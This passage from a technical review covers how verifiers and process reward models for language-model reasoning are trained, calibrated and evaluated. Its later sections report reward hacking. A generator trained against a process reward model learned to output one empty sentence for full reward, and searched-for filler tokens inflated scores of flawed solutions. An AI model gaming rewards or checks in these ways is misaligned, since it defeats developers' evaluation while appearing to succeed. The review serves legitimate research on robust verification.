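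- for each of the three right verdicts, (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
- for each of the five wrong verdicts, (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

Every token in an assessment gets that assessment's advantage. The update makes the tokens in the three correct assessments more likely and those in the other five less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change each probability. If only one of the eight verdicts had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so the update strongly reinforces a rare success.

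The reward depends only on the assessment's last word, so an assessment that rejected the solution for a bad reason, such as claiming that 4 times 24 isn't 96, also gets +1.29 on every token. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains verifiers to judge images, similarly argues that a verifier can earn high rewards by guessing or following superficial patterns.

A verifier gets the most reward from guessing when the labels are imbalanced. If 90% of the solutions in a batch are wrong, a verifier that answers "No" to everything gets an average reward of 0.9. This behavior is also hard to correct under GRPO, because eight identical verdicts on a solution give no training signal.

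Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, faced this problem in both directions, because their generator was mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. They filled every batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that always giving the same verdict would earn only 0.5 on average. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems, and they kept 128 of these 1,024 answers. They excluded problems on which every answer was wrong and chose the answers they kept from many different problems.

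Balancing makes a verifier's scores too high wherever right solutions are rarer than in its training batches, but it doesn't change how the scores rank solutions. If a score of 0.9 is accurate when half the solutions are right, a solution with that score has only a 69% chance of being right when 20% are, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of 100 solutions.

### Does learning to judge improve solving?

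Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model only to judge its own answers also makes it better at solving problems. They trained three copies of each of three small models for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and another for correct verdicts, and alternated between the two rewards for the third. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, followed by accuracy at judging a different model's solutions.

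| Model size (parameters) | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Solving, after alternating | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

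Training to judge worked about as well as training to solve, and it made solutions much shorter. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens per solution after training to judge, compared with 4,458 after training to solve.

The averages don't show the large differences on individual tests. After training to judge, the largest model was 3.8 points better on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 6.4 points worse on a 2025 competition exam. Matching the ordinary training also required fairly little improvement. For the smallest model, a majority vote over its answers to MATH500 scored 52.2% before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

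Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge solutions. Their results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion. But for the largest model, training to solve raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points and training to judge raised it by 5.0, so the difference between the two kinds of training may disappear in bigger models. They tested no models above 7 billion parameters and no tasks outside mathematics.

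Other experiments give mixed results on whether training a model to verify also makes it better at solving problems. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model as a verifier. Its accuracy at solving problems from two competition exams did not change significantly, going from 77% to 78% and from 66% to 68%. Hosseini and colleagues saw their DPO verifier get worse at solving problems early in training. Results were more promising when models trained on both skills. Zhang and colleagues found that practice at each improved the other, and Singh and colleagues report that training one model to write code and compare its own programs raised its coding accuracy by up to 8.7% over ordinary reinforcement learning. It seems reasonable to expect that using reinforcement learning to train a model as a judge will not damage its problem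 solving, and that adding some judging to ordinary training may help a little.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward does not teach calibration

A verifier is calibrated if about 70% of the solutions it scores at 0.7 are correct, and likewise for other scores. Rewarding a verifier for correct verdicts does not make it calibrated.

Suppose that, as far as the verifier can tell, a solution has a 70% chance of being correct. If the verifier writes "Yes" with probability q, its expected reward is

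0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

When a solution is more likely right than wrong, the expected reward keeps rising with q, the probability of "Yes", so training pushes q towards 1. A high q then shows only that the solution is more likely right than wrong. Asking the verifier to state a confidence with its verdict doesn't help either, because the reward doesn't depend on the stated number and so doesn't penalize overconfidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that nothing in such an objective discourages confident errors.

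Now let the verifier state a probability q that the solution is correct, and let the reward be 1 − (q − c)², where c is again the label. The expected reward is

0.7 × [1 − (q − 1)²] + 0.3 × [1 − q²] = 0.79 − (q − 0.7)²,

which is highest when q is exactly 0.7. The squared term is the Brier score, long familiar from weather forecasting. Statisticians call a formula strictly proper if stating the true probability is the only way to get the best expected result. The logarithmic score, which is log q for a right solution and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper.

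| Stated probability that the solution is correct | Expected reward for a matching verdict | Expected value of 1 − (q − c)² | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

Cross-entropy is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, and Cobbe and colleagues' squared error is the Brier score. Both are proper scores, so these older objectives encouraged calibration, which reinforcement learning on verdicts does not. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrow Decision Models*, a design for models that route documents, that when the labels are known, training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a calibrated reward, with less noise. Reinforcement learning is still useful when the verifier writes out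 its reasoning first, because a developer cannot differentiate the score through a choice of words.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the effect of subtracting the Brier score from a right-or-wrong reward when training generators that state how confident they are in their own answers. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the error was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward alone and 0.03 with the Brier score subtracted. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

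They also trained a separate discriminative verifier with cross-entropy on checked answers from the first generator. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, so cross-entropy worked well there too. On six unfamiliar question sets, however, the error was 0.24 for this verifier and 0.21 for the generator trained with the Brier score. A proper objective calibrates a model on questions like those it trained on, but with neither method did that calibration carry over fully to new ones.

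The choice of proper score matters more for a generator than for a verifier, because a verifier doesn't choose the solution it judges. A generator rewarded for correctness plus the logarithmic score can sometimes raise its expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose. If it has a 50% chance of being right and says so, it expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of zero, it gets 0. With the Brier score, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so answering wrongly on purpose no longer helps.

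Garg and colleagues could therefore use the logarithmic score for their verifier, which reads two solutions and rates each from 0 to 10. To avoid infinite penalties, they converted a rating of 0 into a probability of 0.1 and a rating of 10 into 0.9. The best rating for a solution with a 70% chance of being correct is then 7.5, and the best rating for any chance above 90% is 10. They avoided squared error because, they say, it often pushes predictions to the extremes. This tendency doesn't follow from the expected rewards above, so it probably comes from how training proceeds.

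Before training, the model gave nearly everything a high rating. Training taught it to recognise even pairs in which both solutions were wrong, where voting between them does not help. When the researchers added programming problems, the ratings bunched around 5. They took this as a sign that the problems were too hard to assess in the space allowed, so they allowed longer assessments and removed the hardest problems, among other changes.

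### Calibrating with two parameters

A developer can also take a model that already gives probabilities and use checked labels only to correct those probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* with a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI. The model answers multiple-choice questions by giving a probability for each option, without writing any text. It was trained for general decisions, not for judging solutions.

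The checked labels came from 1,024 answers to MATH problems, written by four older models. Agnihotri and Kapoor used them to fit just two numbers, a and b, in the formula

corrected score = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b),

where p is the model's raw probability that an answer is correct. The fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which mostly lowers the scores: a raw 0.7 becomes 0.58. They then froze both numbers and used the corrected score as the reward for training a generator of 1.7 billion parameters, without showing the verifier any answer key.

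| Reward | Generator's accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Ordinary language model as judge, corrected with the same labels | 75.5% |
| The decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random rewards are an important control because some models improve at mathematics under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are uninformative. Here the random rewards had almost no effect, so the verifier's judgements caused the gain. Matching the answer key is a strong result, but it comes from a single training run that used a large verifier to train a much smaller generator.

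It is less clear how much of this is due to calibration. On the generator's own answers, the decision model's calibration error was 0.074, against 0.141 for the ordinary judge, which uses the same underlying model. But the two trained generators differed by only 1.3 points, which was within the noise. For GRPO, a good ranking within each group matters more than accurate probabilities. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so a better verifier could make little difference there.

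The calibration failed on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy of the generator on only the 1,758 problems that it mostly got wrong. The verifier's average score there was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A drop in the share of correct answers would make the scores too high, and 36% of the answers used to fit a and b were correct. The generator still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. One run is not enough to tell whether such a small difference is real.

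Code was harder to calibrate than other subjects. Before correction, only 74% of the programs that the decision model scored above 0.9 were correct, which Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute to the model reading the code without running it. The correction fitted on mathematics left a calibration error of 0.142 on code, and refitting it on 100 labelled programs reduced the error to 0.090.

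## Does a label on the final answer teach a verifier to check the reasoning?

An outcome label applies to a whole solution, but an answer checker bases it on the last line alone. Here is a solution to Beth's cookie problem that makes two mistakes and still gets the right answer:

1. Each batch is a dozen cookies, so Beth bakes 4 × 12 = 48 cookies.
2. Half of the 16 people want cookies, so she shares them among 8.
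3. 48 ÷ 8 = 6, so each person gets 6.

Beth bakes two dozen per batch and shares with 16 people, but the solution uses one dozen and 8 people. Both numbers are halved, so the mistakes cancel in the division and the final answer is correct. The checker labels the solution "right", and a verifier trained using the method of Cobbe and colleagues is trained on that label for every token, including the tokens that contain the mistakes.

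The verifier won't necessarily learn that the mistakes are good. Suppose 100 sampled solutions start with line 1. If 95 of them go on to divide by 16 and answer 3, and the other five make the second mistake, the score that best fits the labels after line 1 is 0.05, so the verifier learns that line 1 is a bad sign. But every solution that continues through line 2 ends in 6, so the best score after line 2 is 1. A verifier that predicted its labels perfectly would therefore approve this solution, and training would penalize a verifier that rejected it, even though that verifier would be checking the reasoning better.

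Outcome labels can therefore teach a verifier to check steps, as long as mistakes rarely lead to right answers and judging the steps is easier for the verifier than working out the answer. Neither condition always holds. For example, a generator can guess an answer and test whether it fits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, conjectures that RLVR encourages this because a matching answer earns the same reward whether the model derived it or found it by searching.

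### Grade school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of labels on final answers and labels on reasoning steps. They trained an outcome reward model on GSM8K with labels from the answer key. For a process reward model, they paid people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

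The outcome-trained verifier's scores on 913 steps it had not seen agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Part of this gap would appear with any verifier. If a solution first goes wrong at step 5, the outcome label marks steps 1 to 4 "wrong" as well, and nobody could predict that from four correct steps. But Uesato and colleagues report similar results for the last step alone, where no later steps remain to be predicted. They suspect that the verifier found it easier to recognise correct steps than to compute the answer internally. This is plausible for the models of 2022, but it also suggests that a verifier strong enough to compute the answer might match its labels more closely and check the steps less.

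They also had people look for wrong steps in solutions with right answers. The table shows how often they found at least one.

| How the generator was trained | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On human-written solutions | Outcome-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
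| On human-written solutions | Step-trained verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On its own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On its own solutions that the outcome-trained verifier scored highest | Outcome-trained verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Every solution in the last column has a correct answer, so a verifier that checked only answers could not have cut the figure from 11.4% to 4.4%. Even more surprisingly, the last two rows show that selecting training solutions with the verifier led to less faulty reasoning than selecting them with the answer key used to produce the verifier's labels.

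The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to be meaningful, because the annotators often disagreed. The 4.4% would fall to 0.6% if it counted only mistakes that both annotators saw, and rise to 8.3% if it counted those that either saw. The step-trained verifier also started as a copy of the outcome-trained one and saw few step labels, so this was not a clean comparison. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer, though one of their examples shows that this can happen. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The generator correctly found six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

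### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH with a much stronger model, GPT-4, and far more step labels, and got a different result. Their step-trained verifier picked a correct solution from the generator's attempts on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well ahead of the outcome-trained verifier. They also tested both on 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 candidate solutions per question. The step-trained verifier got 72.9% right, the outcome-trained verifier 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the outcome-trained verifier did worse than the vote.

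These two verifiers had different training sets. The outcome-trained one saw about ten times as many solutions, while the step-trained one saw solutions that Lightman and colleagues had picked because they were convincing but wrong. So they ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step-trained verifier in place of human annotators and labelled one set of solutions in three ways:

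- a label for each step, up to the first mistake
- one label per solution, from the large verifier's judgement of the steps
- one label per solution, from the answer key

Step labels gave the best verifiers at every dataset size, followed by whole-solution labels from the large verifier, then labels from the answer key. This comparison separates two weaknesses of ordinary outcome labels. Some wrongly mark a solution as correct because bad reasoning reached the right answer. Even accurate labels don't identify where a solution failed. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so labeling another one as wrong teaches the verifier very little.

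Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why their results conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues. In their own experiments, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels gave similar results, and this is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. I find no contradiction in the numbers, but the two studies also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues scored each verifier only by the final answers of the solutions it chose, so their result shows that step labels help find right answers but doesn't directly show how well either verifier checks reasoning.

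### Estimating step labels from outcomes

Paying people to label steps is expensive, and a formal proof checker can label only steps written in a formal language. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gets step labels from an answer key alone. To label a step, it cuts the solution off after that step and has a language model finish the solution several times. An automatic checker then compares each final answer with the answer key.

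If k of N continuations from a step reach the right answer, the step's soft label is k/N. Its hard label is "right" if k is at least 1 and "wrong" if k is 0. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their verifier on the hard labels.

Here is how this might work on Beth's problem, with invented counts for a weak and a strong generator.

| Solution so far | Is the latest step correct? | Weak generator: continuations ending in 6 | Hard label | Strong generator: continuations ending in 6 | Hard label |
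|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth bakes 96 cookies | Yes | 6 of 8 | Right | 8 of 8 | Right |
| Beth bakes 48 cookies | No | 0 of 8 | Wrong | 3 of 8 | Right |
| Beth bakes 48 cookies and shares them among 8 people | No | 8 of 8 | Right | 8 of 8 | Right |

The weak generator continues from 48 cookies, divides by 16 and always answers 3, so the wrong step is correctly labelled "wrong". The strong generator sometimes goes back to the problem's figure of two dozen cookies per batch and starts again from 96. It succeeds three times, so the same wrong step is labelled "right". In the last row, the mistakes have already cancelled, so both generators reach 6 whether or not they correct anything. Continuations therefore do not solve the problem of cancelling mistakes, and here they give the second mistake a perfect score.

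The repair problem gets worse with more continuations. If a generator repairs a mistake with probability q, the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q = 0.1, the wrong step has a 34% chance of being labelled "right" after four continuations and a 57% chance after eight. A correct step on a hard problem has the same chances if the generator succeeds from it one time in ten, so running more continuations makes both steps more likely to be labelled "right". *SCAN* (2025) explains that a verifier trained on such labels estimates the completing model's chance of reaching the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct.

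Wang and colleagues saw this effect in a small test on 160 GSM8K steps that they labelled by hand. Hard labels matched 86% of the human labels with four continuations, but fewer when more continuations were used. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew, but verifiers trained on hard or soft labels performed about equally well.

The method still produced verifiers that beat outcome-trained ones across three generators, by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH500, with 256 candidate solutions per problem. Step-by-step reinforcement learning with the method's verifier as the reward also raised one generator's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an outcome-trained verifier supplied the reward.

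### How good are the estimated labels?

The labels look much less accurate than 86% on harder problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with Lightman and colleagues' human labels, using seven different models to write the continuations. The two sets of labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels, about a fifth of which are wrong according to Gupta and Joshi. Using a stronger model to write the continuations did not help. A general model with 32 billion parameters matched 63.1% of the human labels, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion matched 65.5%.

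To remove repairs, Xie and colleagues had a language model read every successful continuation and discard any that explicitly corrected the step in question. With the 32-billion-parameter generator, agreement rose to 66.7%. They then trained a verifier on the cleaned labels, replaced any label that differed sharply from the verifier's score with that score, and trained again.

One of their examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A solution correctly reached 3 × 7 × 481 but then treated 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. A verifier trained on the uncorrected labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The step's score fell to 42.6 after the repairs were removed, and to 35.8 after retraining. The solution's final answer was wrong, so an ordinary outcome label would have marked it incorrect.

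Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifiers trained on three kinds of step label. They tested each on best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier identifies the first wrong step and the share of error-free solutions in which it reports no wrong step.

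| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Accuracy with best-of-8 selection | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement of each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three verifiers rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The verifier trained on continuation labels was the worst at finding mistakes but, by a small margin, the best at choosing solutions with right answers. A majority vote chose right answers 66.2% of the time, more often than any of the three. So performance on best-of-n selection, the test behind most claims about these verifiers, is weak evidence that they check reasoning. A verifier that does check can even score lower, because it rejects right answers that have bad derivations.

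The reversal also limits what we can conclude from the large gain Lightman and colleagues found for step labels. In the newer test, the step-trained verifier chose among only eight candidates, which left less room for improvement. Its human labels also came from a different generator's solutions, so the ones it had to judge were less familiar.

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions with right answers but wrong steps, which an outcome label would wrongly mark as correct. A verifier trained on Wang and colleagues' labels caught an average of 3.8% of these across the benchmark's four sources, compared with 38.2% for the same model trained on human labels. Some process reward models had in effect become outcome reward models. Four of the models that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final answer in more than 40% of solutions.

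They addressed this by keeping a solution only if the continuations and a language-model judge placed its first error at the same point. This left about 40% of the data. When trained on a larger set filtered this way, a verifier with 7 billion parameters caught 53.9% of the 521 cases, and one with 72 billion caught 58.1%. However, both this filter and Xie and colleagues' correction rely on a language model's judgment, so the labels no longer come from a program alone.

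Giving that language model the reference answer can bias its judgement of individual steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that a judge shown the answer tends to approve flawed steps in solutions that reach the correct answer and reject sound steps in solutions that don't. Voting among several judgements of each step, made without the answer, produced a slightly better verifier, with an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench compared with 66.4.

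Repairs may not be the largest source of error, though. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried calling a step correct only if two or more continuations from it succeeded. This should remove many lucky repairs, but it made the verifiers worse, and stricter requirements made them worse still. In their data, continuations that failed from a sound step apparently did more harm than lucky repairs.

### Can outcome labels do it without continuations?

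Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model directly by feeding it solutions one step at a time and seeing when its score dropped. It got an F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench, close to the 40.1 from continuation labels but well below the 56.5 that a model a tenth of its size achieved with human labels. The outcome model had learned something about steps, as Uesato and colleagues' verifier had, but not enough to locate mistakes reliably in hard problems. The test is a little unfair because the model normally scores only complete solutions.

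Models that reason in writing before they judge may do better. In the same comparison, o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model not specially trained as a verifier for this test, scored 87.9, higher than any of the process reward models. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on problem solving alone teaches a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on outcome labels alone produced a strong step-level verifier, while older methods of deriving step scores from the same labels often failed to locate the mistakes.

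If those results hold up, the problem is more how earlier verifiers used outcome labels than the labels themselves. Writing plausibly helps because a verifier that works through the solution may notice a mistake before giving its verdict, whereas one that has to give a number immediately can rely on any pattern that goes with right answers. But a reward for matching the label would still reinforce an assessment that missed both mistakes in the solution with 48 cookies and 8 people.

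### What the scores respond to

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) changed solutions in controlled ways and measured how much the scores of two process reward models moved. The models were the Qwen verifier released by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues and a Skywork verifier. Both have 7 billion parameters and give scores from 0 to 1.

| Change | Average effect on Qwen's score | Average effect on Skywork's score |
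|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning. For Qwen this seems too strong, because its score falls steeply when the numbers no longer match. But neither verifier can be checking very carefully whether a solution answers the question if its score barely changes when the question is gone. (The paper's text describes Skywork as the better of the two at noticing an unrelated question, which doesn't fit these averages.)

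They then used GRPO to train a small generator on problems from a 2024 competition exam, with a verifier's score as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork verifier, the reward climbed above 0.8 while the share of right answers never passed about 4%. On problems from the 2025 exam, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. When a language model rephrased the trained generator's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, a loss of 43% of the gain.

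This figure comes from one verifier and one small generator. Rephrasing alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since it hardly affected ordinary solutions in the earlier test, though that test used the larger Skywork model. The other 57% of the gain is not evidence of better reasoning either. Tiwari and colleagues attribute it to content, but so few answers were right that the higher-scoring content was mostly wrong.

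Training against Qwen failed in a different way. The generator learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This received a reward of 1.0, while the number of correct answers fell to zero. Qwen looks for the first wrong step and scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so a solution that makes no claims loses no points. Better error detection would not have fixed this, because the sentence contains no errors. An answer key would have rejected it, so even a good process reward model benefits from an additional outcome check.

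Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the small Skywork verifier, adding 100 tokens, typically connectives such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions that the search had not used. The same method had little effect on the larger Skywork model and none on Qwen. But resistance to this attack did not protect Qwen during training, when it ended up giving full marks to an empty opening sentence.

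### Recognising a solution without being able to write one

Some of a verifier's reliance on wording comes from how it calculates its score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs that can use the same model, data and training loss. An explicit reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole solution. An implicit reward model computes a score from the probability of writing the solution, using V-STaR's formula β log(V/G), where V is the solution's probability under the trained model and G is its probability under the original model.

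An implicit model is both a verifier and a generator, but it can learn to judge answers that it can't write. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be extremely hard. They trained implicit and explicit versions of a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, the implicit version preferred the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit version 98.0%. The implicit version produced no valid routes when it had to write them itself.

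Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct solution at least δ higher than every wrong one while raising its total probability of writing a correct solution by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 10, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that started with a one in a trillion chance of writing a correct solution would still have only about one chance in 45 million.

This supports using outcome labels, but the task is unusually favourable. A route has no reasoning behind it that could be wrong, so the label covers everything that matters, whereas in a word problem it would cover only the final answer.

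Implicit models have a different weakness. Raising a solution's score means raising the probability of its exact tokens, which may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models on human-style preferences about general chat responses, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were usually more accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit models did as well or better. Generative verifiers that use the probability of "Yes" as their score behaved like the explicit models.

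## Does a trained verifier still work on harder problems and stronger models?

Developers most want verifiers to check newer models' solutions to new, often harder problems. But verifiers are trained on solutions from models available at the time, with labels from problems that already have an answer key or tests. A verifier can therefore do well on examples like its training data and still fail on the solutions developers most need it to check.

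### From easy comparisons to hard ones

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested this for code in *Aletheia*. Their verifier reads a contest programming problem and two to five candidate programs, exactly one of which passes every test. It has to identify that program without running any code. Eight language models wrote the candidates. Four were weak, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were stronger models from the same families, with 27 to 70 billion.

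In an easy comparison, every wrong program fails at least half of the tests, while in a hard one the wrong programs pass 70% to 90%. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers of three sizes on 50,000 easy comparisons of programs written by the weak models, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for naming the correct program. They evaluated the verifiers on new problems under four conditions. One matched the training data, and each of the others changed one thing. The last added misleading comments, such as a claim that a wrong program was the official solution or that an inexperienced developer wrote the correct one.

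| Verifier size (parameters) | Like the training data | Stronger generators | Hard comparisons | Misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

Guessing would score about 32%, since the lists are spread evenly over the four lengths. The smallest verifier does not score much higher than that on hard comparisons. The largest loses little accuracy with stronger generators or misleading comments, but its error rate nearly triples on hard comparisons, from 12% to 33%.

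Venkatkrishna and colleagues report an average drop of 4.85% for stronger generators and 14.2% for hard comparisons. These averages seem to include verifiers with less thorough training, because the three in the table lose 5.1 and 17.2 points on average. The stronger generators' programs cover 1,051 problems, compared with 456 in the baseline test, presumably because those models solved problems that the weak ones could not. Some of the first drop may therefore come from harder problems. The hard comparisons cover only 137 problems, so a different selection could change the second figure considerably.

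### What the training needs at each size

GRPO takes a lot of compute, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. One version wrote short explanations instead of long reasoning. Another learned only from assessments that named the correct program. The third used DPO on stored assessments instead of ones the verifier wrote during training. The table gives the average score over the four tests.

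| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Without long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Without wrong assessments | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| Without fresh assessments | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |

Fresh assessments help the smallest model most, because it almost never gave a correct answer before training and so had little to gain from good examples it hadn't produced itself. At 14 billion parameters, they add only 6.6 points, and training on stored assessments takes about a fifth as much compute per step. Training on wrong assessments as well as correct ones adds 12 to 13 points at every model size. Without the wrong ones, training also became unstable in the larger models.

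Long reasoning helps the largest model most, but the table's comparison also reflects a difference in token limits, because the version without long reasoning had a quarter of the limit. With both versions limited to 4,096 tokens, the reasoning style alone added 8.4 points at 14 billion parameters and only one or two points at the smaller sizes. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens added another 17.9 points at 14 billion, 13.7 at 7 billion and 6.6 at 1.5 billion.

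On hard comparisons, long reasoning was the only part of the method that clearly helped the largest verifier. The three versions with long reasoning scored between 65.2% and 67.6%, and the version without it scored 44.2%. Among those three, the lower-compute DPO version scored slightly higher than the full method. Spotting a program that fails one test in five probably requires working through what the program does, which the other two parts of the method don't provide.

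### Prompted models that judge one solution at a time

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Variation in Verification*. They prompted 15 language models, none specially trained as verifiers, to reason in writing and then judge solutions one at a time as correct or incorrect. The same models wrote the solutions. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts, and all had an answer key that the verifiers did not see.

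Zhou and colleagues found that the verifiers they tested rejected far fewer wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. They counted only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution, so harder problems do not explain the drop.

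Zhou and colleagues found a plausible reason why wrong solutions from strong generators are harder to detect. Weak generators contradict themselves, make simple arithmetic mistakes or stop without an answer. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads like a correct one. When another language model checked wrong solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

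As problems got harder, verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. Many verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

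This habit can make a verifier less accurate than random guessing. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution and accepts the wrong solutions that match its answer, which are about half of them. Zhou and colleagues saw scores below chance on their hardest multiple-choice reasoning problems.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before answering. These too accepted fewer correct solutions on harder problems and rejected fewer wrong ones from stronger generators, though the second effect was milder. Unlike the other models, they also rejected fewer wrong solutions on harder problems. All the models tested are well behind today's best, so the study's percentages are out of date. The dependence on the generator may well persist, since generators have improved along with verifiers.

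### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree about stronger generators, most likely because of how *Aletheia* defines an easy comparison. The wrong program in an easy comparison fails at least half of the tests, whether a weak or a strong model wrote it. This separates the generator's strength from the subtlety of its mistakes, but it also removes most of the effect that Zhou and colleagues describe, in which stronger generators make subtler mistakes. *Aletheia* tests subtle mistakes separately, in the hard comparisons, and its verifiers do badly there too. In practice, a stronger generator would often make subtler mistakes, so the drop of about 5 points probably understates how much worse a verifier would do.

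The strong generators in *Aletheia* are also only moderately stronger than the weak ones, leading those from the same family by 5 to 13 points on a separate coding benchmark.

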